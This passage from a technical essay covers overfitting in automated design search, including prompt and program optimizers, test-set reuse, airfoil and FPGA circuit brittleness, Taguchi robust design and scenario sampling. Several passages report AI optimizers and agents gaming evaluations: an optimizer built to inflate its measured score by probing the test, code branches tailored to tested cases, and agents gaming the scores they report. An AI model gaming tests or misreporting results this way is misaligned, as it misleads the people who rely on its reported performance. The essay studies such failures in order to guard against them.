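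A design with an inflated score can still be a good choice. On TREC, the larger set also led to better instructions, raising the smaller Qwen model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, the real gain did not detectably improve. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, another prompt optimizer. With 16 items, its reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. On GSM8K, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for instructions that were 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, its reported gains were within 3 points of the real gains, but the real gains were no larger than with 16.

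### What repeated feedback gives away

The calculation for the best of 1,000 designs assumes that someone wrote all 1,000 before seeing a score. In a loop, each design depends on the scores of earlier ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the two cases for T designs and N random test cases. If the designs are independent of the test, the measured averages stay within roughly √(log T / N) of the true ones. A simple strategy that uses earlier scores can push the error up to about √(T/N). For T = 1,000, ignoring constants, the second figure is about twelve times the first.

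Gallego derives a guarantee that depends on how much feedback the optimizer receives:

r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

- B is the range of possible scores in one scenario (1 if scores run from 0 to 1).
- N is the number of scenarios, which must be independent random draws from the conditions of use.
- k is the number of bits of feedback that the optimizer receives during the whole run.
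- β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

With probability at least 1 − β, no design proposed in the run has a true score more than r below its measured score.

The proof counts the designs that the optimizer could have proposed. Each new design depends only on the feedback so far and on random choices unrelated to the test. With k bits of feedback, the optimizer can propose at most 2^(k+1) designs, counting the starting design, and this list is fixed before anyone draws the scenarios. For any one design on the list, the probability of an overstatement larger than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Multiplying by 2^(k+1), setting the result equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

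If the optimizer runs for ten rounds and learns only whether each new design beat the current one, then k = 10. With N = 3 and β = 0.05, the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 3.00 = 10.62. Dividing by 6 gives 1.77, and the square root is 1.33, so r ≈ 1.33B. This guarantee is uninformative because no score can be wrong by more than B. To bring r down to 0.1B, the tester would need about 530 scenarios.

In each round, Gallego's loop returned a speed for each of three configurations, which is much more than one bit. At 64 bits per speed, k = 1,920 over ten rounds. This raises the radius r to 14.9B, and reducing it to 0.1B would take about 67,000 scenarios.

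Much of the problem comes from the small number of scenarios. Even for a single design with no search, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.71B with three scenarios, and reaching 0.1B takes about 150. The bound also describes the worst case, so a radius above B means only that overfitting cannot be ruled out from the search scores. Most of the speedups in Gallego's audit did transfer. Counting 64 bits per speed is also an overestimate, since the last digits of a timing are mostly noise.

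A better proof could not shrink r by much, because Gallego also constructs an optimizer that inflates its score at the same rate. Suppose that scenarios come in 12 equally common types and the test contains 48 random scenarios. Each type appears four times on average, but by chance some appear more often than others. The optimizer arranges the types in six pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that scores σ above a neutral program in one type and σ below it in the other. Whether the submitted program beats the neutral one shows which of the two types is more common in the test. After six such results, the optimizer writes a program that does well in the more common type of each pair and badly in the other. This program's true average equals the neutral program's, but its measured score is higher.

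With m types, the expected inflation is at least (σ/8)·√(m/N) if m is at most N/4. If σ is half the range B, this lower bound is about 3 points on a 100-point scale in the example, and the inflation in Gallego's simulations was about 14 points. The attack uses k = m/2 bits, so the inflation grows as √(k/N), as r does.

This only works if a program can recognize the type of scenario it is in and change its behaviour accordingly. A GPU kernel can do this, as the sumcheck branch showed, but a scheduling rule with one adjustable number cannot do well in an arbitrary half of the types and badly in the rest.

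Recognition is harder when there are too many possible values to list. A few branches can cover the standard moduli in lattice cryptography, but not 100,000 possible transform sizes. Gallego proves that the expected inflation is at most 2σL·√(μ/N) for a program that names L values, where μ is the probability of the most likely value and σ is the most that naming a value can change the score. This bound does not apply to programs that sort values into ranges. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, naming single values produced only about 2% as much inflation as using ranges.

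### Errors that more scenarios cannot remove

Both r and the optimizer's curse shrink as N grows, because the measured average approaches the true average of whatever the test samples. If scenario s has share p(s) in the test and q(s) in use, the remaining error for design x is

Σ (p(s) − q(s)) · c(x,s),

and N does not appear in it. In the running example, a score function that draws requests only from scenarios 1 and 2, in their usual proportion, wrongly favours S over M whether it tests a thousand requests or a billion. Likewise, more evenly spread data would have made the bucket-scatter kernels look safer without revealing how they handle a crowded bucket.

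The difference between p and q can be subtle. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built three new test sets for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. All three used correctly labelled images from the same pool, but they differed in how reliably human workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test for the set with the most reliably picked images, and 11.8 points lower for the set that best matched the original selection rates.

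More scenarios do not protect something that the score omits, either. The optimizer can trade it away, but it can also damage it without any gain in score. An edit that damages untested code leaves the score unchanged, so the loop keeps the damage whenever the same proposal contains an improvement elsewhere. In the table-lookup kernel, for example, the correct constant and the one that was off by 5 would have earned the same score. In Hu and Tang's loops, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation were better than the instructions they would have replaced. If edits to code are anything like this, a branch that no test runs is more likely to get worse than better.

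### Evidence that test sets can survive heavy reuse

Popular machine-learning benchmarks have held up much better than the theory of repeated feedback suggests. Thousands of researchers have tuned models against them, which in theory should have made them useless years ago. Recht and colleagues also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and tested about a decade's worth of models on both new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept almost the same order. Each additional point on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Later models' lead therefore grew on new images, whereas it should have shrunk if they had gained it by overfitting.

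Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to a difference between the old and new images. They could not rule out that reuse of the test set also contributed, by about the same amount for every model.

Competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform, allow a cleaner comparison. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data, the public part, during the competition, and a separate part decides the final ranking. The split is usually random, so both parts have the same distribution. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions, the largest with about 35,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Where they found signs of overfitting, the effect was typically below one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had a non-random split or very little test data, in one case 90 public examples. They suggest 10,000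 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Some contestants do overfit. In a competition to detect Higgs bosons in simulated collision data, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It fell from first place to eighth in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). A plot of its results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

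AI agents can also reuse a test without overfitting to it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. The agents saw only a validation score for each attempt, and scores on held-out data rose along with the validation scores. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether an attempt had beaten the previous best. When the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score above all else, the gap between validation and held-out results exceeded 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

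Other work on research agents is less reassuring. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing each agent's final submission by its test score rather than its validation score raised the share of competition medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents gaming the scores they report. But the best of many test scores is also partly luck, so those figures probably exaggerate what better selection could achieve.

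### Why small program-search loops may differ

The table lists the studies by how much test data the search reused.

| Study | Reused test cases | Feedback from them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roelofs and colleagues | At least 3,171 in the four largest accuracy competitions | One score per submission | Overfitting typically under 1 point |
| Bertran and colleagues | 5,000 or more | One score or one bit | No visible overfitting |
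| Hu and Tang | 256 | Which rewrite won | Score inflated by 1 to 5 points |
| Hu and Tang | 16 | Which rewrite won | Score inflated by 13 to 20 points |
| Gallego | 3 | Speed and correctness in each | 30% of gains failed to transfer |

Hu and Tang's two rows are the best evidence that the number of cases matters, since the loop was otherwise the same. Gallego's formula also supports this, since raising N from 3 to 5,000 with k = 10 reduces r from 1.33B to 0.03B. The last row is not directly comparable to the others because the held-out configurations were deliberately different from the tested ones. The 30% therefore reflects both reuse and a changed distribution.

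Feedback is also more detailed in many program-search loops. A Kaggle contestant gets one number for thousands of hidden examples, while a kernel optimizer sees which configuration is slow and can target it. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed restricting feedback further, with a leaderboard that changes a contestant's score only after a large enough improvement. On 1,785 Kaggle submissions, its ranking nearly matched Kaggle's. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the sample is small, so restricting feedback doesn't replace the need for enough data.

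The expressiveness of programs may matter as much. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. When models succeed and fail on the same images, one is unlikely to win by luck. But two versions of a program with almost identical text can perform very differently in one scenario, because a single added branch can change the result there without affecting the others.

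Bertran and colleagues attribute their agents' good results to the simplicity of the successful strategies. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token description, the training data and some starter code matched the original model, within a 5% margin, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A message that short cannot carry much information about thousands of validation examples, but it can list three side lengths. "Write a fast routine for 32, 64 and 128" describes an overfitted Fourier transform, so simplicity offers little protection against overfitting when one sentence can describe the whole test.

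### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause | Do more scenarios of the same kind help? | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in picking the best score | Yes | Rescore the finalists in fresh scenarios |
| Feedback that reveals the test | Yes, but it may take hundreds or thousands | Coarser feedback, new scenarios during the search, a held-out check |
| Test conditions unlike those in use | No | Different scenarios or weights, including worst-case, tail and distributionally robust objectives |
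| Something the score omits | No | Measure it, then add it to the score or set a limit |

A small amount of fresh data can correct the reported gain. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared and the typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This rescoring does not change which design is chosen, but fresh data can improve that choice too. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) found this for programs that describe logic puzzles and similar problems to a solver. Choosing the final program on separate validation instances, and keeping the original if nothing beat it, raised the average speed on held-out instances for all ten search methods.

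A statistical correction is another option. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate, which pulls surprisingly good results back towards what was plausible beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. Hu and Tang took theirs from pilot runs. With 16 items, their corrected loops ended 2.1 points below the loops that kept the best score, though the difference could be chance. The correction may still work better for a single choice among finished designs than for a long search.

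None of this helps when the test conditions are wrong. Design S would pass again on a held-out set from the same source as the nominal scenarios, because that set would contain just as little of scenarios 3 and 4.

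## Physical designs tuned to one condition, and Taguchi's robust parameter design

Aerodynamicists and circuit designers ran into brittle optimized designs decades before language models wrote programs. Their optimizers were simpler, but their scores had the same weakness. Overfitting is also easier to see in the shape of a wing than in code. Manufacturers already had an experimental method for making products less sensitive to heat, wear and uneven materials, and robust-design methods still use ideas from it.

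### Airfoils with a bump for each tested condition

Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, started from an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed with traditional methods in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. A numerical optimizer then changed the shape to reduce its drag in a flow simulation. It could move each point s on the surface outward by

Δn(s) = Σ Gₖ · (1/k) · sin(kπs/L), summed over k = 1, …, K,

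where L is the length of that side of the airfoil and the amplitudes Gₖ are the numbers to optimize. A larger K lets the optimizer shape finer details.

The first score was the drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and airspeed. It varies in flight because an aircraft needs a higher one when it slows down. With no limits on the shape, the optimizer made the airfoil too thin to build, so Drela fixed the pitching moment (the wing's tendency to twist), the angles of the front and rear edges, and the thickness at two points.

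With 40 free parameters, the optimizer reduced drag by 13% according to the text, or 16% if calculated from the drag values printed there. But the gain disappeared almost as soon as the lift coefficient moved away from 1.25, and adding parameters narrowed the useful range further. Drela judged the optimized airfoils considerably worse in practice than the original.

The cause was a small bump that the optimizer had added to reduce drag. At these low speeds, air separates from the wing's surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. This leaves a pocket called a separation bubble, and the mixing inside it causes drag. The bump filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift coefficients, the air separated from the bump itself and formed a bigger bubble than before. At higher ones, the air became turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increased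 friction and soon led to a stall.

The usual remedy is multipoint optimization, which applies the weighted sum J(x) to the drag at several flight conditions. The first multipoint score for the Daedalus airfoil was

J(x) = ⅓ · c(x, 1.0) + ⅔ · c(x, 1.5),

where c(x, 1.0) is the drag of shape x at a lift coefficient of 1.0. The two conditions are the ends of the expected flight range. Drela also optimized the RAE 2822, an airfoil for flight near the speed of sound, at one, two and four Mach numbers (speeds as fractions of the speed of sound).

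| Airfoil | Tested conditions | Bumps | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalus | Lift coefficient 1.25 | 1 | Less drag there, much worse elsewhere |
| Daedalus | 1.0 and 1.5 | 2 | Still worse in practice, but less so |
| Daedalus | Six, from 0.8 to 1.6 | 6 | Slightly better in the lower part of the range |
| RAE 2822 | Mach 0.74 | 1 | 37% less drag there, considerably more at lower speeds |
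| RAE 2822 | Mach 0.68 and 0.74 | 2 | No improvement above Mach 0.74 |
| RAE 2822 | Four, from Mach 0.68 to 0.76 | 4 | Better overall, with the sharp rise in drag delayed to a higher speed |

Each bump worked much like a branch in a program, written for one tested condition. A wing cannot check which condition it is in, but the optimizer could fit each bump to one condition because the bubble, or the shock wave on the faster airfoil, was in a different place under each.

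The bumps would merge into a smooth surface if the tested conditions were close enough together. Drela therefore suggests that the number of conditions has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of design parameters. Every condition needs its own flow simulation in every round, and the number of rounds was several times the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters would roughly quadruple the number of simulations. Limiting the curvature of the surface takes less computation, but it may rule out the best shapes, and nobody knows in advance how strict the limit should be.

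The choice of conditions and weights also took some trial and error. The two-point score needed a 1:2 weighting to protect the upper part of the range, which was more important. The six-point score included points outside the expected range of 1.0 to 1.5 to leave some margin at the ends.

Optimizing for more conditions would not have corrected every fault. In an early attempt on the RAE 2822 airfoil, the score set a minimum thickness at only one point. The optimizer kept that thickness and cut drag by 40%, but it made the rest of the load-bearing section too thin for an airliner. The score had no requirement to prevent this at any speed. Drela replaced the one-point minimum with a limit on strain across the whole section. The optimizer then hollowed out the underside in front of that section, which might also be impractical to build.

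*Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, a Purdue master's thesis, replaces the fixed conditions with randomly sampled flight speeds. The resulting airfoil was no better than the conventionally optimized one at the design speed but had at least 32% less drag at other conditions.

### Circuits that depended on their chip

Unlike a simulated wing, a circuit tested on a real chip is exposed to conditions that nobody chose. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reconfigured by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells, but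 no clock or external components. Each cell responds within nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones are about 100,000 times longer.

Each design was a string of 1,800 bits, and the algorithm kept a population of 50. It loaded each design onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the design by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. Only 32 cells affected its behaviour, and some of those had no connecting path to the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells at a constant value still degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggests that such cells may affect their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

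During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 43.0°C, the output for the higher tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. At 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone had brief pulses of 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only by the natural delays of its components, which change with temperature.

The best circuit also lost about 7% of its score when Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

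Retellings can make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes it as working only at the lab's temperature, but the original measurements show a small, gradual loss of performance outside the temperature range in which it evolved. Later tests, however, confirmed that it performed worse on another chip of the same model.

A more recent circuit failed much more completely. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at an entirely different frequency, around 30 kHz. On the original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7°C, the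 circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it warmed up.

Whitley and colleagues also ran a hand-designed oscillator on four chips. It worked on all of them, at frequencies between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. This suggests the chips differ only slightly and that the evolved circuit was unusually sensitive to the differences. The comparison is imperfect because the hand-designed circuit did not have to hit a target frequency.

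Thompson proposed scoring each design on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The original search had taken two to three weeks, with about 250,000 tests of five seconds each. Running the chips in parallel would take no longer, while testing ten conditions one after another on a single chip would take 20 to 30 weeks. According to Whitley and colleagues, Thompson later created such a controlled test environment, called the Evolvatron, and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) continued this work.

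Another approach is to redesign the circuit when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes evolvable hardware that can redesign and reconfigure its own circuits while operating on space missions, in places colder than −220°C or hotter than 470°C. This avoids having to compromise on one design for all temperatures, but the equipment has to detect the failure and be able to wait for a replacement design.

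### AI agents and physical design

Language models now optimize physical designs too, but researchers have mostly tested these designs under the same conditions used in the search. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla et al., 2026) compares language-model optimizers, including OpenEvolve, with classical ones on aerodynamic tasks ranging from airfoils to cars and whole aircraft. The searches use surrogates, which are fast approximations of a full simulation. For a delta wing, the surrogate takes 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor, while the full simulation takes about 450 hours of processor time.

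Some of the airfoil tasks already use multipoint scores. In one of them, the surrogate's drag figures for the best designs were within 2.67% of those from XFOIL, a conventional flow solver. In a task that maximized lift divided by drag at a single flight condition, the gap was about 9% for the best design. The larger gap may not result from using a single condition, since taking a ratio magnifies errors in the drag.

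The car results were less believable. All the optimizers produced cars with very low reported drag but an unrealistically drooping rear end. Fazliani and colleagues could not check these shapes in a full simulation because the simulator's licence was restricted. Their diagnostic tool suggested adding a minimum ground clearance at the rear, a requirement that had been missing, as wing thickness had been for the airliner.

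These checks can expose an inaccurate surrogate or an impossible shape, but they do not show how an airfoil performs between the flight conditions used to score it, where the Daedalus airfoils did badly. Fazliani and colleagues list robustness and uncertainty-aware objectives as ongoing work.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) has 47 engineering tasks for AI agents. It deliberately has them improve a design on a fixed problem instead of separating training from held-out tests. Some of its score functions average several scenarios or random inputs to make shortcuts harder, but its battery task uses a simulator with fixed parameters. In that task, the agent looks for the fastest way to charge a lithium-ion cell without exceeding limits on voltage, temperature and electrode damage. The fastest safe schedule will usually run close to at least one limit, so an older cell or a warmer room could push it over.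 A tester would have to rerun the finished schedule with different cell parameters to find out.

The two benchmarks' main results therefore don't show how brittle AI-optimized physical designs are outside the tested conditions. The older evidence is a good reason to check, especially for analog circuits, which makers can test at the extremes of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature.

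### Taguchi's method step by step

Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, developed robust parameter design for manufacturing. Factories can often reduce variation by buying better materials or controlling temperature more tightly, but this costs money. Engineers using Taguchi's method look for a design that the variation has little effect on, instead of reducing the variation itself.

1. The engineer lists the control factors, which the designer can set, such as the size of a component. The engineer also lists the noise factors, which vary in use, such as temperature. Each factor gets two or three test levels.
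2. A control array specifies which designs to build. Seven control factors with two levels each allow 128 designs, but a standard array tests only eight. The array is orthogonal, which means that any two columns contain every combination of levels equally often.
3. A noise array specifies the test conditions in the same way.
4. The engineer crosses the arrays by running every design in every condition. Eight designs in four conditions make 32 runs.
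5. For each design, the engineer converts the results into a signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better.
6. For each control factor, the engineer chooses the level with the higher average ratio. If the product has a target value, such as a certain voltage, a factor that shifts the average without affecting the ratio can then bring it to the target.
7. The chosen combination is often one that nobody has built yet, so the engineer runs it to confirm the prediction.

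The following noise array covers three noise factors for a circuit.

| Condition | Temperature | Supply voltage | Chip batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | A |
| 2 | Low | High | B |
| 3 | High | Low | B |
| 4 | High | High | A |

Each pair of levels from any two noise factors occurs once, so four test conditions can replace all eight as long as the factors act separately. But a circuit that fails only at low temperature and low voltage on a chip from batch B would pass all four tests, because none of them includes that combination.

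The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the goal. For n results y₁, …, yₙ with average ȳ and standard deviation s, the three standard ratios, in decibels, are:

- Smaller is better, as for delay or drag: −10 log₁₀( (1/n) Σ yᵢ² )
- Larger is better, as for strength: −10 log₁₀( (1/n) Σ 1/yᵢ² )
- A target value is best: 10 log₁₀( ȳ² / s² )

The method works only if a control factor changes the effect of a noise factor, which statisticians call an interaction. Let x be the setting of a control factor and z the level of a noise factor, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Suppose the result is

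y = α + βx + γz + δxz.

The noise then gives y a variance of (γ + δx)²σ². If δ is zero, the variance is γ²σ² for every x, so changing x cannot make the product more robust. Otherwise, setting x = −γ/δ removes the effect of the noise, if the designer can choose that value.

For example, a circuit's delay in nanoseconds might be 50 + 2x + 6z − 5xz, where x is −1 or +1 for two versions of a component and z is −1 when the circuit is cold and +1 when it is hot. The first version has a delay of 37 when cold and 59 when hot. The second has delays of 51 and 53. The second version is slower on average, 52 against 48, but temperature barely affects it. An optimizer that tested only cold circuits would select the first version, which is 14 nanoseconds faster when cold, and could not detect the interaction between component version and temperature.

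### What statisticians objected to

Statisticians generally welcomed Taguchi's aim but criticized his statistical methods, especially the signal-to-noise ratios and the crossed arrays. Vijayan Nair edited a panel discussion of these arguments in the journal *Technometrics* in 1992.

The circuit shows how the ratios can mislead. The smaller-is-better ratio is −33.8 dB for the first version, whose delay varies by 22 nanoseconds, and −34.3 dB for the second, whose delay varies by 2. A higher ratio counts as better, so the first version scores better despite varying more. The ratio is calculated from the average of the squared results, which equals the squared average plus the variance. That is 48² + 11² = 2,425 for the first version and 52² + 1² = 2,705 for the second. When the average is large compared with the variation, the ratio mostly measures the average. An engineer who looks only at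 the ratio cannot tell whether a change improved the average, the variation or both.

The ratio also depends on quantities unrelated to the design. In the running example, design R has a better ratio than design S, but S would have the better ratio if every request also spent 60 milliseconds on a network, whichever design handled it.

Critics of crossed arrays object that they use runs to estimate the wrong effects. With seven control factors in eight designs and three noise factors in four conditions, the 32 runs yield 32 estimates: one overall average, seven effects of control factors, three effects of noise factors, and 21 interactions between a control factor and a noise factor. No runs are left to estimate interactions between two control factors. If such an interaction exists, it distorts the estimated effect of some other control factor, and the predicted best combination may perform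 badly in the confirmation run.

A combined array puts control and noise factors in a single plan, and the engineer estimates only the effects that seem plausible. If five of the interactions are worth estimating, there are 16 quantities to estimate in total, so a suitable plan might need only 16 runs. With all 32 runs, it could also cover some interactions between control factors. The engineer fits an equation like the one for y, but with all the factors included, and uses it to calculate the variance for any setting. However, the engineer may have left out an important interaction.

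Crossed arrays are simple because they test every design in the same conditions and include every interaction between control and noise factors. They are also easier to justify when runs are cheap. The choice of array matters most when each run requires building a prototype.

Robust design has a long history, but evidence on how well it works in industry is limited. *Perspectives on robust design* cites a survey of papers from two design conferences between 2011 and 2021, which found few systematic attempts to validate the methods or measure their effects in companies. Most of the evidence came from simplified academic examples.

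### Scoring the average and the variation separately

The simplest alternative to a signal-to-noise ratio is to report the average cost μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x) as two numbers. An engineer can then look for the lowest σ(x) among designs whose average is acceptable. If an AI optimizer needs a single number, the score can be

J(x) = μ(x) + λ · σ(x),

where λ states how much average performance the user would give up for less variation. The table applies both kinds of score to the running example. Except in the last column, the four scenarios count according to how often they occur.

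| Design | Average | Standard deviation | Average + 1 standard deviation | Smaller-is-better ratio | Ratio with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 14.20 | 10.93 | 25.13 | −25.1 dB | −32.8 dB |
| M | 13.04 | 2.91 | 15.95 | −22.5 dB | −25.9 dB |
| R | 15.12 | 0.38 | 15.50 | −23.6 dB | −24.0 dB |

M has the better smaller-is-better ratio when scenario 4 has a weight of 2%, but R has the better ratio when all scenarios are weighted equally, which raises scenario 4's weight to 25%. A noise array normally gives every condition equal weight, so an engineer who picks extreme levels for the noise factors also makes rare conditions count for more.

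With the mean-variance score, M has the best score when λ is below about 0.82, and R does when λ is higher. M's average is 2.08 ms lower and R's standard deviation is 2.53 ms smaller, so their scores are equal when λ is 2.08/2.53. S never has the best score because M has both a lower average and less variation. Some users prefer the variance σ² to the standard deviation, which moves the switch from M to R to a λ of about 0.25 per millisecond. That number changes if the delays are measured in seconds.

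Standard deviations penalize unusually good results as well as unusually bad ones. Suppose a change to R lowers its cost in scenario 4 from 17 to 5 and leaves its other costs the same. Its average falls to 14.88, but its standard deviation rises to 1.44. With λ = 1, its score worsens from 15.50 to 16.32, so the optimizer rejects the improvement. Worst-case and tail objectives avoid this problem because they depend only on the highest costs.

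A standard deviation is also hard to estimate from a few scenarios. With three random scenarios and normally distributed costs, the typical error is nearly half the true value. An optimizer that compares hundreds of designs will therefore tend to pick one whose variation looks small by luck.

A noise array would fit easily into an AI loop, since the score function only has to run each proposal in the listed conditions. But Taguchi's experiments choose among a small set of designs, such as the 128 in the example above, and AI optimizers have far more freedom. The Daedalus airfoil optimizer had 90 parameters and made a bump for each of six conditions, and a program can just as easily contain a branch for each of four test conditions. Fixed arrays are therefore best suited to designs with only a few adjustable numbers. If the optimizer can rewrite a whole program, the tester also needs conditions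 that change during the search or stay hidden until it ends.

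## Sampling scenarios and checking on held-out ones

The tester can make it harder for an optimizer to fit a design to each test condition by drawing scenarios at random from a probability distribution instead of using a fixed list. Random draws also let the tester calculate how many scenarios a test needs.

### Describing what can vary

The tester lists everything that varies in use, gives each quantity a range and a distribution, and specifies which quantities vary together. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) did this for an AI optimizer that writes programs for radio receivers. In one task, the program had to recover a signal that arrived along six paths. For every transmission, the simulator drew a random strength for each path. It also drew random delays of up to 14.6 microseconds and frequency shifts of up to 7.5 kHz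 for all paths but the first, so the optimizer could not tune a program to particular delays. However, the score used only two signal-to-noise ratios, 13 and 16 decibels, so the optimizer could still tune a program to those two noise levels.

Drawing each quantity separately is simple, but it gets combinations wrong when quantities are related. Suppose a server receives its largest requests, a tenth of the total, during the busiest tenth of the day. Heavy traffic and large requests then occur together in 10% of use but in only 1% of separate draws. Drawing whole records from a log of past use preserves these relationships, although the log contains only conditions that have already occurred.

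Random draws can include combinations that a small noise array leaves out. The four-condition array for the circuit never combined low temperature, low voltage and a chip from batch B. If all eight combinations are equally likely, 23 random draws have a more than 95% chance of including that one.

Random sampling can also leave gaps. Ten independent draws miss any particular tenth of a temperature range 35% of the time. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For ten scenarios, the tester divides the range of each quantity into ten slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the values of different quantities at random. The test then samples every tenth of the temperature range and every tenth of the voltage range exactly once. But the method barely improves coverage of combinations. Only 10% of these ten-scenario tests include a scenario with a temperature in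 the hottest tenth and a voltage in the lowest tenth, compared with 9.6% for independent draws.

If the tester already knows which conditions matter, random sampling wastes runs. In the running example, testing each design once in each of the four scenarios and weighting the results by share of use gives its exact average. Random sampling is useful when conditions can combine in too many ways to list.

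### Fresh draws or a fixed set

A score function can draw its scenarios once and keep them, or draw new ones in every round. With new draws, a branch written for the last round's values doesn't help in the next round, but the scores become noisier. In the running example, design S gets a better average than M 41% of the time with ten random draws and about 15% of the time with 50, even though M is better overall. A loop that keeps the design with the best score so far will therefore often keep one that was tested on easy scenarios.

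The loop can reduce the noise by running the current best design and its challenger in the same new scenarios. S and M both do badly in scenarios 3 and 4, so some of the noise cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The variance of that difference is about half what it would be with separate draws, the same reduction as doubling the number of scenarios. However, the current best design has to run again in every round.

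Robotics engineers have long used fresh draws to train controllers, a method they call domain randomization. The controller learns in a simulator that randomly changes friction, weights, sensor delays or lighting between trials, within set ranges. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, but if the ranges are wide enough, they include the real robot's conditions. The controller may fail on the real machine if the ranges are too narrow, and it may become slow and cautious if they are so wide that it learns to handle conditions that never occur.

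For AI program search there is less evidence. Gallego leaves the idea of changing held-out scenarios between rounds to later work.

### How many scenarios are enough

A scenario that makes up a share p of use is missing from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N. Scenario 4 makes up 2% of use, so the probability that it is missing is 0.82 with ten draws and 0.36 with 50. It takes 149 draws to bring that probability below 0.05.

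The same calculation gives a guarantee for a finished design. The tester first defines a failure, which could be a wrong output, a cost above some limit or a slower run than the baseline. Suppose the design fails in more than a share ε of use. The probability that N fresh scenarios reveal no failure is then less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting e^(−εN) equal to β and solving for ε gives

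ε = ln(1/β) / N.

If the design passes all N scenarios, the tester can conclude with confidence 1 − β that its failure rate is at most ε = ln(1/β)/N. For 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is about 3, so the bound is 2% after 150 passes and 0.1% after 3,000. If a cost above 50 counts as a failure, design S has a failure rate of exactly 2% and a 36% chance of passing a test of 50 scenarios.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than showing that it is low. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) recommends testing a finished design on a new batch of random scenarios. By Hoeffding's inequality, a batch of at least ln(2/β)/(2ε²) scenarios gives a measured rate within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − β. For a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, that is about 4,600 scenarios.

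Choosing among several designs also requires more scenarios. Suppose the tester has K candidates before drawing any scenarios, runs them all in the same N scenarios, and picks one that never fails. Each candidate with a failure rate above ε passes with a probability of at most e^(−εN), so the probability that at least one of them passes is at most K · e^(−εN). Setting this equal to β gives

N = ln(K/β) / ε.

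The table applies these formulas to a failure rate of 2% and 95% confidence.

| Purpose of the test | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Show that one finished design fails at most 2% of the time | 150 |
| The same for a choice among 10 candidates | 265 |
| The same for a choice among 1,000 candidates | 496 |
| Measure one design's failure rate to within 2 points | 4,612 |

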